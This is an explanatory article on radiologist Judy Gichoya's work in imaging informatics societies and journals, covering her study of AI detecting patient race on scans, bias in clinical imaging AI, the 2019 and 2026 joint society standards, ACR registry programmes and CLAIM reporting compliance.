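# Judy Gichoya's work in radiology informatics societies and journals on standards for clinical AI

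## Gichoya's offices and view of bias in imaging AI

Judy Wawira Gichoya is an interventional radiologist, a doctor who uses medical images to guide procedures, and an associate professor at Emory University in Atlanta. She also works in imaging informatics, the study of how hospitals and researchers store, move, analyse and use medical images and related data. Much of that field now deals with AI models used to detect disease on scans, such as a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. Gichoya studies whether such models work for every patient, and she holds posts at a journal and in professional societies that publish research and guidance on the same question.

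Gichoya earned her medical degree at Moi University in Kenya. RSNA's *Member Spotlight*, a 2022 profile from the Radiological Society of North America, describes her later training, which included a master's in health informatics and a radiology residency in Indiana, then a fellowship in interventional radiology in Oregon. She became interested in radiology when an uncle had a stroke and the family had to drive two hours for a head scan, then wait a week for the result, in a country with about 200 trained radiologists. Her interest in computing grew out of HIV care. Brown (2025) recounts in *Beyond the Algorithm* that she saw Kenyan clinics struggle to track even who was dying and who was getting antiretroviral drugs, and that an open-source medical records project showed her how software could help. At Emory she co-directs the Healthcare AI Innovation and Translational Informatics (HITI)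 Lab, which builds image datasets, tests models for bias, checks how they perform in working hospitals and trains students.

### The societies and the posts

The Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) is a membership society for clinicians, hospital IT staff, scientists, developers and vendors. It had 2,500 members according to its *Impact Report 2022* (2023). It runs courses and an annual meeting, publishes a journal and helps to write technical standards for image data. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) also runs courses and a large meeting, and publishes the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. The American College of Radiology (ACR) is the main US professional body for radiologists. It issues practice parameters, which describe recommended practice but do not have the force of law. It issued one on AI in 2026.

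The three often work together. They all signed a 2019 statement on the ethics of AI in radiology, and SIIM's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) lists a syllabus for teaching radiology AI that they published with the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. None of them can keep a product off the market, a power that in the United States belongs to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

SIIM's *Board of Directors* page lists Gichoya on the board from 2022 to 2028. SIIM's list for 2025–2026 shows her second term running from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2028, so her first began in 2022. SIIM (2024) also announced her induction as a fellow on 28 June 2024. Winship Cancer Institute's *Judy Wawira Gichoya, MD, MS*, an Emory profile, is the source for her journal posts. It combines two titles, associate editor and program director of the journal's Trainee Editorial Board, which teaches trainees to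 review and edit research. Her RSNA committee seats are listed in the 2022 profile and may have lapsed since.

| Post | Dates | What it lets her do |
|---|---|---|
| Director at large, SIIM | 2022 to June 2028 | Cast one of eleven board votes |
| Co-chair, SIIM Research Committee | Named in 2022 | Lead the committee with Bradley Erickson |
| Fellow of SIIM | Since 2024 | Vote on new fellows |
| Associate editor, *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* | Listed in 2026 | Assist the editor in chief |
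| Program director, Trainee Editorial Board | By 2022; still listed in 2026 | Direct the training programme |
| Member, RSNA/ACR Common Data Element Steering Subcommittee | Listed in 2022 | Help steer work on standard data fields |
| Member, RSNA Committee on International Radiology Education | Listed in 2022 | Take part as one member |

A SIIM director can decide very little alone. Under the *Bylaws of Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine* (2023), the board acts collectively to set the society's goals and policies, approve budgets, appoint committees and confirm the editor in chief of its journal. Six of its eleven voting members must attend to make a quorum, and only the chair or four directors together can call a special meeting. At-large directors may serve two three-year terms, so Gichoya has to leave that seat in 2028, though she could then stand for an officer's post.

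The journal works similarly. According to RSNA's *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence Editorial Board* page, the board assists the editor in chief, and its members review manuscripts and write detailed comments. An editor can therefore influence individual papers but has no independent power over policy. She has even less standing at the ACR. Its bylaws provide for a council and a Board of Chancellors, and the Emory profile lists her as a member of the college, with no seat on either. A document that one of these bodies issued during her time in office is therefore evidence of her own work only where it names her.

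### What the 2022 race study found

Gichoya gained wide attention with *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in May 2022. The paper showed that ordinary deep-learning models can identify a patient's self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally thought impossible. The preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), appeared the previous July and listed its authors in nearly alphabetical order, with Gichoya ninth. She is first of 23 on the published paper. In *Potential for racial bias raises concerns for radiology AI*, Ridley (2022) describes her as the team's leader and reports that the paper changed significantly in peer review but kept the same conclusions.

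The paper defines race as "a social, political, and legal construct" and uses patients' self-reported race as the label. It does not claim that races differ biologically. Gichoya has had to repeat this point ever since, because people hear that AI can detect race from an X-ray and conclude that race must be biological.

The team used nine datasets. Three large collections of chest X-rays, two of them public and one from Emory, covered about 209,000 patients and 680,000 images. The others were mostly much smaller: the hand X-rays came from 691 patients and the chest CT model learned from a dataset of 512. The paper reports accuracy as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one patient who belongs to a group and one who does not, and the AUC is the chance that the model gives the first the higher score. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model 1.0. For identifying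 Black patients the results were:

| Image type | Same dataset | A different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT, whole scan | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck spine X-ray | 0.92 | None listed |
| Hand X-ray | 0.91 | None listed |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | None listed |

The right-hand column matters most because a model can score well on data from its own hospital by learning patterns specific to that hospital. In that column, the evidence for chest X-rays is very strong and the evidence for CT is good, but the other image types were not tested. For hand X-rays, the paper also gives a lower figure of 0.87. Only the chest X-ray models covered Asian patients; the others distinguished only between Black and White patients.

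The researchers then tried to find out what the models were detecting, starting with traits that might stand in for race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, breast density 0.54, and breast density and age together 0.61. Diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65, while the models given the images scored above 0.95. Clipping the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density hardly changed the result, and neither did looking only at patients with no abnormal finding.

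The AUC did fall substantially in one test, to 0.75, when the team trained on chest X-rays with disease spread equally across the groups. Rebalancing usually means discarding data, so the drop does not prove that the model had relied on disease to tell the groups apart, but this result is the hardest to reconcile with the others.

They also degraded the images. Shrinking them to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and the models still did better than chance at 4 by 4. Noise lowered the AUC to 0.74–0.80, and blurring lowered it to 0.64–0.72. When a filter removed broad shapes and kept fine texture, the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise the images as X-rays, but the models could still identify race. In most cases the models did nearly as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it.

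So no single trait or region explains the finding, but Gichoya and colleagues allow that several features together could account for part of it. They also discuss an earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues, which got an AUC of only 0.66 from the chest X-rays of 1,296 patients. They suspect that its training method explains the low score, but they could not check this without access to the data.

Later work has narrowed the claim. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* applied the same question to ultrasound videos of the heart. Models predicted age and sex well, but race less accurately. What success they had with race carried over poorly between institutions and seemed to come from known confounders, traits that vary with race in large patient populations. The study covers one type of image and does not explain the chest X-ray results, but it shows that the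 ability to predict race is not universal. In Endovascular Today's *An Interview With Judy Wawira Gichoya, MD, MS, FSIIM* (2024), Gichoya said the original finding had stood the test of time and that nobody yet knew why the signals exist.

The study did not show that any model treats patients worse because of race. Its authors say that they established no new disparities, but then write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes. That claim relies on earlier research, chiefly by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who found that chest X-ray models wrongly labelled Black and female patients healthy more often than White and male patients. The two findings are consistent, but establishing a causal link between them would require a separate experiment. Either way, there is good reason to check models by race, sex and age, and to record self-reported race in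 image datasets so that others can check too.

### Bias depends on where a model is used

Gichoya told Brown that bias "is not just a mathematical function" but "exists in context". In her view, finding it means looking at subgroups, shortcuts and the setting where a hospital uses the model. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (2023), a review article by Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues, sets out this position at greater length, following a model from the choice of task to its use on patients.

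The review defines bias as systematic error that enters sampling or testing when someone favours one outcome over others, deliberately or not. The authors think a purely statistical reading of this misses too much, as a well-known case from outside imaging shows. The developers of a commercial algorithm meant to identify patients who needed extra care got the arithmetic right but chose the wrong thing to predict. They left out race and used past healthcare costs as the measure of need. Black patients had cost less because they were less likely to seek or receive care, so the algorithm referred fewer of them than White patients who were just as ill.

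Fairness is the standard of equal treatment a developer chooses for a model, and the possible standards conflict. Individual fairness means treating similar patients alike. Group fairness compares whole groups, such as Black and White patients, and has several versions. A developer can hide race from the model, or aim for demographic parity, which usually means equal rates of positive results in each group, or for equalized odds, which means equal error rates. Hiding race is difficult with images, because the race study found that a model can read race from almost any patch of an X-ray. The review advises against relying on any of these formulas alone and recommends that developers decide what bias means for a given model together with clinicians, patients and communities.

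Subgroup performance is how well a model does on one part of the patient population, such as an age group, a racial group or emergency patients. A model can do well on average but badly on any of these groups, and buyers often can't tell. The review cites a study of 151 imaging AI products that the FDA had cleared by November 2021, in which only 4% came with patient demographics for their test data.

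A shortcut is a feature that accompanies a disease in the data but is not the disease itself. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It will then score well on old images but miss the newly arrived patient who has no tube yet, whom it was meant to help. Adding data from more varied patients will not necessarily fix this. Leo Anthony Celi, a co-author of the race study, told MIT EECS for *Artificial intelligence predicts patients' race from their medical images* that more representative data "is not a panacea".

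Two further problems, automation bias and drift, arise only after a hospital starts using a model. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. In one experiment that the review describes, pathologists classifying liver cancers did no better when an AI assistant was right and did worse when it was wrong. Drift is the gradual loss of a model's performance as patients, scanners or software change. Few hospitals have the means to monitor for drift, so a failing model can go unnoticed.

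Cano Abadía and Goisauf (2026), who have no tie to Gichoya, reach a similar view about context in *Beyond the algorithm*. They argue that principles such as fairness may have no effect unless someone connects them to a particular clinical setting. Their literature review and thirteen interviews, mostly within one European cancer-imaging project, show that practitioners share this concern but are too limited to show that connecting principles to a setting works.

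### Whether to use a model that helps only some patients

Gichoya thinks that searching for a perfect model is impractical and that using an imperfect one can be ethical if safeguards go with it. In Brown's interview, she gave the example of an HIV prevention model that improved outcomes in men but not in women. "I would still deploy it because it saves lives," she said, adding that she would investigate why women were not benefiting and put solutions in place for them.

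This could leave women worse off than before. If the model directs a prevention programme's limited staff and appointments towards men, women could get less of both, and a clinician who trusts a low score may stop asking a woman about her risk. The promised investigation may also never happen. Gichoya's own review gives reason for this concern in its account of a sepsis model from the records company Epic, which 180 customers representing hundreds of hospitals were using. At Michigan Medicine, the model raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. No planned monitoring had caught the problem, and Epic overhauled the model after outside researchers published these results.

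Her argument holds if women keep at least the care they already had and if someone is responsible for finding out what went wrong, with funding and a deadline. The interview includes no figures on how the women fared, so the example doesn't show whether their care got worse. A clinic could also use the model only for men and leave women's care as it was until the investigation is finished. This would keep the benefit she wants to protect and remove most of the risk, provided the men's programme does not draw on the same staff and budget.

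## The joint society standards of 2019 and 2026

Radiology's professional societies have twice issued joint standards for people who use AI on patients. Gichoya helped write the ethics statement that seven societies published in 2019. When the ACR and SIIM completed a practice parameter for imaging AI in 2026, she was on SIIM's board but not on the committee that wrote it.

### The 2019 ethics statement

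The ACR, RSNA and SIIM produced the statement with the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, the Canadian Association of Radiologists and two European societies, one for radiology and one for imaging informatics. They took comments from patients, radiologists, regulators and others on a draft until April 2019. On 1 October they published a summary in four journals: *Radiology*, *Insights into Imaging*, the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* and the *Canadian Association of Radiologists Journal*. SIIM (2019) called it an "aspirational statement" in its press release.

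The summary, *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2019) by Geis, Brady and colleagues, has 18 authors, including patient advocates, lawyers and a philosophy professor. Gichoya is listed thirteenth. Some of the authors represented societies, but the summary does not specify which ones. The press release lists society posts for several of them, including Marc Kohli, then SIIM's chair-elect, but does not mention Gichoya. Neither document shows that she represented SIIM or any other society. Her term on SIIM's board began three years later.

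The statement has three parts, on data, algorithms and practice. Each ends with questions that the people responsible for a model should be able to answer.

The part on data covers consent, privacy, ownership and bias. Bias can come from the choice of patients and from equipment, because scanners process images slightly differently. The authors want users to know how the developer documented the training data, including features traditionally linked to discrimination, and who labelled the images. Users should also know what the developer did about any bias and how to allow for what remains.

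The part on algorithms covers how a hospital will evaluate a model before using it and how it will notice if performance declines. Geis and colleagues considered deep-learning models "virtually incomprehensible" with the technology of 2019. As a more practical safeguard, they suggested a mechanism that stops the model and alerts people when the model's outputs change or its certainty falls below a set level.

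The part on practice deals with automation bias. The authors thought this risk might be greatest in poor areas, where there may be no local radiologist to overrule the machine. They ask how much human oversight a tool needs, whether the test data match the patients it will serve, how to detect unintended discrimination and when not to use AI.

The statement sets no minimum standard and no penalty. A hospital could ask itself what it had done to check its data for bias, truthfully answer "nothing", and break no rule. The statement does say that properly chosen regulatory boards should vet tools before use and that monitoring afterwards "must be enforced", but it does not say who should enforce it.

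### The steps in the 2026 practice parameter

Many of the 2019 questions became recommended steps in the practice parameter. The ACR (2025) opened a draft to its members for comment on 15 August 2025, and AuntMinnie's *ACR issues draft of AI practice parameters, technical standards* gives the deadline as 26 September. The ACR's Council approved the parameter in early May 2026, and SIIM (2026) called it the industry's first comprehensive "operating manual" for using AI in clinical work. The Council voted on a text headed Resolution 13, and the final wording may include amendments by the Council. ACR parameters take effect on 1 October of the year they are approved.

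The ACR resolution covers tools that detect, measure or prioritise findings on images, as well as generative AI that the FDA does not yet regulate. It excludes AI built into the scanner to produce the image. Its steps can be illustrated with a practice that wants a tool to flag collapsed lungs on chest X-rays.

A physician first takes the request for a tool to the practice's AI governance group. At least one member must be a physician who specialises in diagnostic imaging, and the others should come from fields such as medical physics, IT, data science and law. Any member who asked for the tool and anyone from the company that makes it should stay out of the decision. The minutes should record which risks the group accepted and what would lead it to withdraw the tool.

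The group then judges the tool against clinical, technical and business criteria. If the practice treats children but the tool works only for adults, the group should write down why it chose the tool and what it will do for the patients left out.

Local acceptance testing comes next. The practice runs the tool on its own images, either on a separate system or with a few users, and checks the results against criteria set in advance, so that it doesn't just accept whatever score the tool gets. The images should come from different scanners and vary in quality, and the criteria should suit the practice's patient groups and types of scan. FDA clearance cannot replace this test because, as Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026) explain in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, a cleared product can still perform differently at a hospital whose patients or routines differ from those in the development data.

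Physicians need training before they use the tool and again after each new version. They should know how a patient's age, gender, race or ethnicity may affect the tool's performance. The practice keeps an inventory of every tool in use, with its version, intended patients, test results and monitoring data.

Once the tool is running, the practice should monitor it continuously and report at intervals on accuracy, drift and subgroup performance. It should log each time a physician accepts or rejects an output and decide who has authority to switch the tool off. The resolution suggests stop rules, under which the tool would be switched off if it gets significantly worse for children, if the system keeps sending it children's scans by mistake, or if physicians keep overriding its results for children.

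The resolution therefore covers fairness in testing, training and monitoring. It also lists civil rights and disability law among the rules the governance group should consider. However, it sets no limit on how much performance may differ between groups, and its stop rules do not mention race, even though Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found racial gaps in chest X-ray models.

The reason may be practical, since a hospital nearly always knows a patient's age but may not have race data linked to its scans. The makeup of the committee that handled comments may also have mattered. One member, Marla Sammer, had co-written an article on AI devices and children that the resolution cites, though the document does not show who proposed the rules. A practice can add a stop rule for racial groups if it has the data.

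The demands on manufacturers are lighter. The FDA already requires them to supply instructions for use, and the resolution says they should warn customers before installing a new version. It only encourages them to summarise their training data, report results by subgroup and say when an update changes those results.

Even this was an improvement on the ACR's 2025 draft, whose monitoring clause did not mention subgroups. The ACR had presented the draft as covering bias mitigation, and the clause on acceptance testing did mention them.

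| Subject | Draft for comment, 2025 | Text put to the Council, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Track performance; no mention of subgroups | Report on accuracy, drift and subgroup performance |
| Physicians' overrides | Practices may track them | Practices should log them |
| Manufacturers' disclosure | No mention of training data or subgroup results | Encourages both |
| Stop rules | None | Suggests three, all about children |
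| Further training | Encouraged after some time in use | Required after each new version or change of use |

Gichoya was a SIIM director when the Council approved the parameter. She was not on the thirteen-member writing committee, which included three SIIM representatives, or on the committee that handled comments. The resolution does not list SIIM's board or record a vote by it, so it gives no evidence that she shaped the text. According to the ACR announcement, her 2019 co-author Tessa Cook of the University of Pennsylvania chaired the writing committee, and Nabile Safdar, another 2019 co-author, chaired SIIM's board.

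### How a good average can hide a weak result

A hypothetical example shows why the added wording on subgroups matters. A practice tests a tool on 1,000 patients with a disease, 900 from a larger group and 100 from a smaller one.

| Group | Patients with the disease | Found by the tool | Detection rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 900 | 828 | 92% | ±1.8 points |
| Smaller | 100 | 72 | 72% | ±8.8 points |
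| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | ±1.9 points |

The tool misses 28% of patients in the smaller group and 8% in the larger one. The smaller group has a tenth of the patients but more than a quarter of the missed cases. A report that gave only the average detection rate of 90% would not show this difference.

The margin of error measures how far chance could have moved the result. For the smaller group, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 100), or about 0.088, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 81%. Even 81% is well below the larger group's rate, so 100 patients are enough to detect a gap this wide, but not a gap of five points. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 310 patients.

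Small practices will struggle to find even 100 cases. If 2% of the relevant scans show the disease and one patient in ten belongs to the smaller group, a practice needs about 50,000 scans to collect 100 cases from that group, which takes five years at 10,000 scans a year. After one year it would have about 20 cases and a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so it could barely distinguish a rate of 72% from one of 92%. By the time it had enough cases, the manufacturer might well have replaced the version being tested.

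The practice can partly solve this problem in acceptance testing by searching its archive for past patients in the smaller group who had the disease. This works only if its records identify the group and go back far enough. Monitoring depends on new patients, so a small practice needs subgroup results from the manufacturer or data pooled with other hospitals.

### ARCH-AI, Assess-AI and accreditation

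The ACR runs two programmes to get practices to follow these steps. The ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI, or ARCH-AI, began in June 2024 and recognises facilities that attest to good practice. The criteria in the ACR's *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information* are a governance group, an inventory, a cybersecurity or compliance check, a selection process, local testing, training and monitoring. The document doesn't mention subgroups or fairness, so a facility can earn recognition without comparing results between groups of patients. Coombs and colleagues, two of whom work for the ACR, write that the criteria are deliberately "not prescriptive" so that organisations can adapt them.

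Participation has grown since December 2024, when Southcoast Health was one of 13 US health systems with the recognition (Southcoast Health, 2024). Radiology Business' undated article *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* gives a later count of 22 systems with 965 facilities. In 2026, the ACR announced the first site outside the United States, Inselspital, the university hospital in Bern.

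Assess-AI is a registry that tracks how AI tools perform in practice. It covers at least twelve uses, including detecting collapsed lungs, brain bleeds and spinal fractures. A hospital sends in the tool's outputs, the radiologists' reports and details of each scan, all without patients' names. A language model extracts the radiologist's finding from each report, and the registry measures how often the tool agreed. Hospitals can compare their agreement rates with national figures and look into individual disagreements. Coombs and colleagues also recommend comparing subgroups, such as those based on age, sex or scanner manufacturer.

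By June 2026, Assess-AI had enrolled 26 health systems with 171 facilities, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*, a report from the society's annual meeting. That is far fewer than the earlier figure of 965 facilities for ARCH-AI, which asks its sites to register for Assess-AI. The two programmes may count facilities differently, but many recognised sites have probably not yet enrolled in the registry.

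If 26 health systems used the same tool and pooled their data, with each contributing 20 diseased patients from the smaller group in the example, the margin of error would fall to about four points. But the result would be an average, and the tool could still perform much worse at one of the health systems.

Another weakness of the registry, which adding hospitals will not fix, is that it compares the tool with the radiologist's report rather than the patient's true condition. Suppose radiologists trust the tool's negative results and overlook 10 of the 28 patients it missed. They will report those 10 as healthy, and the registry will count ten agreements. Automation bias would thus make the tool look better, because the detection rate calculated from the reports would be 72 out of 90, or 80%, when the true rate is 72%. Hospitals could check for this by using later scans or diagnoses to follow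 up some cases where the tool and the radiologist agreed.

Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that the ACR launched AI accreditation on 1 December and that ten pilot sites will start in early 2027. The programme builds on the practice parameter and will assess how facilities choose, test and monitor their tools. In March 2025, Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program* reported that the ACR expected to retire ARCH-AI once accreditation was in place. Outside assessment would be a real improvement on attestation, especially if assessors ask to see results by subgroup.

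### Whether guidance should stay voluntary

The ACR describes its parameters as educational tools. It says a conscientious physician may depart from them for good reason, and it warns against using them in court to judge a clinical decision. They can still have some legal weight. The resolution cites a case in which the Iowa Supreme Court refused to treat an ACR standard as a national rule, but also an Arizona case in which a concurring opinion called such standards useful for deciding what care a patient was owed.

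There are good reasons not to make every step compulsory. Nobody has established how large a gap between groups is acceptable, and that depends on what care the patients would get otherwise. A tool that finds 72% of cases could be very valuable in a hospital with no radiologist at night, which fits Gichoya's view that an imperfect model can be worth using with safeguards. Requiring every practice to test 100 diseased patients from every group would also exclude small and rural practices. The resolution lets them share staff or use regional support instead. The ACR also needs a parameter in place before it can accredit anyone, and Cook said at the June meeting that accreditation takes time to build.

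The main objection is that the practices most likely to follow voluntary guidance are already careful. The resolution also would not require a practice to stop if it followed every step, found the 20-point gap in the example and recorded it in the minutes as an accepted risk.

Voluntary disclosure by manufacturers is harder to defend. A company that has tested its product on different groups already has the results and could easily publish them, whereas a small practice might need years to produce its own. Yet the resolution makes practices and physicians responsible and liable for the care they give with AI, while leaving the company free to withhold information those practices and physicians need. In 2019, Gichoya and her co-authors wrote that developers must ultimately meet the same "do no harm" standard as physicians. The ACR's Transparent AI program lets companies publish how they trained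 and evaluated their models, but the ACR describes this as voluntary too.

Large health systems can refuse to buy a tool without subgroup results. Small practices have less bargaining power and would gain most if the FDA required disclosure. Local testing could reasonably be left to guidance, because what a practice can test depends on its size and patients.

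## Editing Radiology: Artificial Intelligence and training its reviewers

*Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* uses a reporting checklist called CLAIM to ask for a model's subgroup results, which it can do long before a hospital considers buying the model. Gichoya edits for the journal, directs the board that trains some of its reviewers, and sat on the panel that helped revise the checklist in 2024.

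### How the journal handles a manuscript

RSNA launched the journal in January 2019 and publishes six issues a year. According to RSNA's July 2026 fact sheet, the journal has an impact factor of 20.1, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles, and ranks first among 217 journals in radiology and related fields. Authors want to publish there, so they have good reason to supply what its editors ask for.

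Charles Kahn of the University of Pennsylvania edits the journal and leads its editorial policy. He had four deputy editors at the time of *The changing landscape of radiology*, an early interview published by the European Society of Radiology. By March 2026 he had six deputy editors and 35 associate editors, including Gichoya. Submissions had grown so much that RSNA hired a full-time staff deputy editor, Madeline Cappelloni.

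As Cappelloni explains in *Introducing Radiology*, she evaluates each submission's presentation, methods and likely impact, then passes her findings to the other deputy editors and Kahn. Reviewers then comment on the manuscript. Accepted articles appear online within two to three weeks.

An associate editor has the most influence through review comments on submitted papers. If a paper reports that a model detects collapsed lungs very accurately, a reviewer can ask how many of the patients already had a chest tube and how well the model performs on the rest. The authors may then have to run a new analysis. Gichoya's research prepares her well to ask such questions, but journals normally keep reviews confidential, so outsiders can't trace her decisions on particular papers or tell whether she is stricter about bias than her colleagues.

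Her signed articles are public. The Winship Cancer Institute profile lists seven in the journal between May 2025 and March 2026, including the joint teaching syllabus. With Hari Trivedi, who co-directs the HITI Lab with her, she wrote *Are AI Models Using Shortcuts to Detect Breast Cancer Risk?*

### The Trainee Editorial Board

RSNA announced the first twelve members of the Trainee Editorial Board in 2019. Trainees serve for two years and review up to six manuscripts a year within the journal's ordinary review process. They learn about peer review, biostatistics, research design and journalistic ethics. They can also contribute to the journal's blog, social media and journal club, attend the editorial board's annual meeting and join quarterly calls with Kahn.

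If each trainee is still limited to six manuscripts a year, the 35 trainees of March 2026 could write up to 210 reviews annually. A director who taught them all to look for missing subgroup results could affect far more papers than she could review herself. However, the 2019 announcement does not describe a director's duties or mention Gichoya.

She held the post by 2022, but it is unclear when she started. Paul Yi, a member of the first class, interviewed her in the journal's podcast episode of 26 March 2021. The episode description lists her as an assistant professor at Emory and a data scholar at the National Institutes of Health, but does not mention the trainee board (RSNA, 2021). She may have taken over later, but this is weak evidence because such descriptions rarely list every post a guest holds. The first class's two-year term would have ended in about 2021, so she may never have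 directed it.

Trainees have done visible work for the journal. Yi was already hosting the podcast in April 2020, according to Chartable's list of episodes, and a month later he interviewed two of CLAIM's creators. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (2026), a post on the journal's blog, the trainee Kay Wu argues that radiologists can't safely hand a task to AI unless they understand the task well enough to notice the AI's mistakes. Wu is describing automation bias as a problem for medical training, because residents who rely on AI too early may never acquire the skill to check it.

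Gichoya has also published with trainees. *Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models in Health Care* (2025) has ten authors, three of whom were on the trainee list in March 2026. Two of the three also co-wrote *Agentic AI in Radiology* (2026). Winship Cancer Institute lists Gichoya last on both, the usual position for a medical paper's senior author. These papers are good evidence that she works with people on the board, although the collaborations may have begun elsewhere.

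### Where the trainees come from and where they go

The board has grown and become more international since 2019.

| | First class, 2019 | List of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 12 | 35 |
| Trainees in the United States | 11 | 22 |
| Countries represented | 2 | 9 |

In 2019, the only trainee outside the United States was in Amsterdam. In 2026, RSNA listed five in Germany, two in Canada and one each in China, France, Italy, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Zimbabwe. These are where trainees live or work, and some may have grown up or trained elsewhere. Only two of the 35 were outside North America and Europe, and none were in South Asia or Latin America. Reviewers who know how hospitals work in those two regions or in Africa could spot assumptions that others miss, such as that a radiologist will check every result.

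Six of the twelve trainees from 2019 had become associate editors by March 2026: Hesham Elhalawani, Matthew Li, Kirti Magudia, Jeffrey Rudie, Paul Yi and John Zech. RSNA featured two later trainees, Merel Huisman and John Mayfield, in a podcast episode about their time on the trainee board. By March 2026, Huisman was an associate editor and Mayfield was a deputy editor. At least eight of the journal's 41 deputy and associate editors, or about one in five, were therefore former trainees.

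The journal recruits from the programme, but this doesn't prove that the training made the trainees' careers. RSNA selected them because they were already promising, and six of the original twelve held a PhD when they joined. The journal also picks its own editors and considers reviewers who perform well, so trainees could impress the people who would later appoint them. A fair test would compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Even if the programme did help the first class, some or all of the credit may belong to Kahn or to an earlier director.

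### What authors should report

John Mongan, Linda Moy and Kahn published the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM) in the journal in March 2020. Kahn announced in *Staking our CLAIM* that the editorial board had adopted it for submitted manuscripts. The checklist applies to any specialty that uses images, including pathology and dermatology, and to tools that create images or process radiology reports as well as those that make diagnoses.

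Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, presented an update written with Mongan, Moy, Kahn and Seong Ho Park. It has 44 items, two more than the original. Several of them would help a reader judge whether a model works for every group of patients:

| Subject | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| Data sources | Where the data came from and how well they match the patients the model should serve |
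| Patient selection | The criteria for including patients, such as age, sex, race and care setting |
| Patient characteristics | Demographic and clinical traits in each part of the data, and any bias they could cause |
| Performance | Results for demographic subgroups, and the groups for which the model works best and worst |
| External testing | Results on data from elsewhere, such as another hospital, or a reason for leaving this out |
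| Code and data | What is available, where to find it and on what conditions |

The "parts" of the data are the sets that researchers use to train, adjust and test a model. Authors should describe the patients in each one, because a model trained and tested mostly on young men could look excellent and still fail on older women. The update asks authors to put all their code in a public repository, but they may share their data under conditions or not at all.

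For each item, authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and the update encourages them to explain the last two. They can therefore omit subgroup results and say so. They can also report a large performance gap between groups and still follow the checklist, because CLAIM covers what authors disclose and doesn't set a minimum standard for a model's performance. CLAIM also applies only to published research, so a company that sells a model without publishing a study of it never has to complete the checklist.

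Gichoya took part in the update as one of 72 people who completed a Delphi survey, in which experts answer successive rounds of questions to reach a consensus. She was not one of the paper's seven authors, and the paper does not report individual answers, so it is unknown whether she argued for the wording on subgroups. The survey also led to the removal of an item under which authors were to define their data elements by reference to a standard dictionary. Gichoya had served on the RSNA/ACR subcommittee for such elements, but her view of the change is also unknown.

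The trainee board has a stronger connection to the update, whose joint first authors, Ali Tejani, Michail Klontzas and Anthony Gatti, were all members at the time. Through the programme, three early-career researchers took a leading part in revising the rules the journal uses to assess its papers.

### How well published papers comply

Papers on imaging AI typically report about two-thirds of the applicable items on the CLAIM checklist. In *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, Koçak and colleagues (2025) combined 33 reviews that used the 2020 checklist to evaluate studies. Eighteen of the reviews, covering 993 studies, gave figures for the share of applicable items that a paper reports, which averaged 63%. Among 421 papers that the team examined individually, the median was 68%.

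Eleven items were missing from at least half of the papers to which they applied. They included a description of the patients in each part of the data, measures of statistical uncertainty, an analysis of the cases the model got wrong and an explanation of how researchers handled missing data. Without these, a reader can't tell whom a model was tested on or whether a difference between groups is larger than chance would produce.

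It is hard to say how much the checklist has helped. Compliance was higher in papers published after its release than in earlier ones, but Koçak and colleagues found no significant upward trend from 2020 to 2024. Papers in high-impact journals complied more closely, perhaps because those journals review more strictly, though the study did not test this. The study also cites research showing that journals in the field rarely require AI checklists.

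Results are similar in reviews of particular diseases. Bhandari, Scott, Weilbach and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies*, examined 138 brain tumour papers from 2018 to 2021, which reported an average of 20 of the 42 items. *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* (2025) covered 325 papers, which earned 98% of the available points for their titles and abstracts but only about half for their methods, where most of the detail about data belongs. Scores rose over the years.

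Two reviews from 2026 found higher averages. In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity*, which concerns heart damage from cancer treatment, 34 imaging studies averaged 71% on the updated checklist, but only 32% had tested a model on outside data. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, which concerns disease around dental implants, reports average compliance of 73.3%, but none of its studies described the patients in each subset of the data or tested a model on outside data.

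The rise from 20 of 42 items (48%) to more than 70% is hard to interpret because the reviews cover different diseases and used different versions of the checklist. A raw score out of 42 also counts items that don't apply to a paper as missing. The rising scores within the bone tumour review are better evidence of progress because the same team assessed all the papers.

Averages also hide the items that matter most for fairness, as the dental studies show. Subgroup results are even harder to track because CLAIM includes them in broader items on performance instead of giving them a separate item. Koçak and colleagues counted a partly reported item as reported. If someone applied that rule to the 2024 checklist, a paper that gave only overall accuracy could get full credit for performance.

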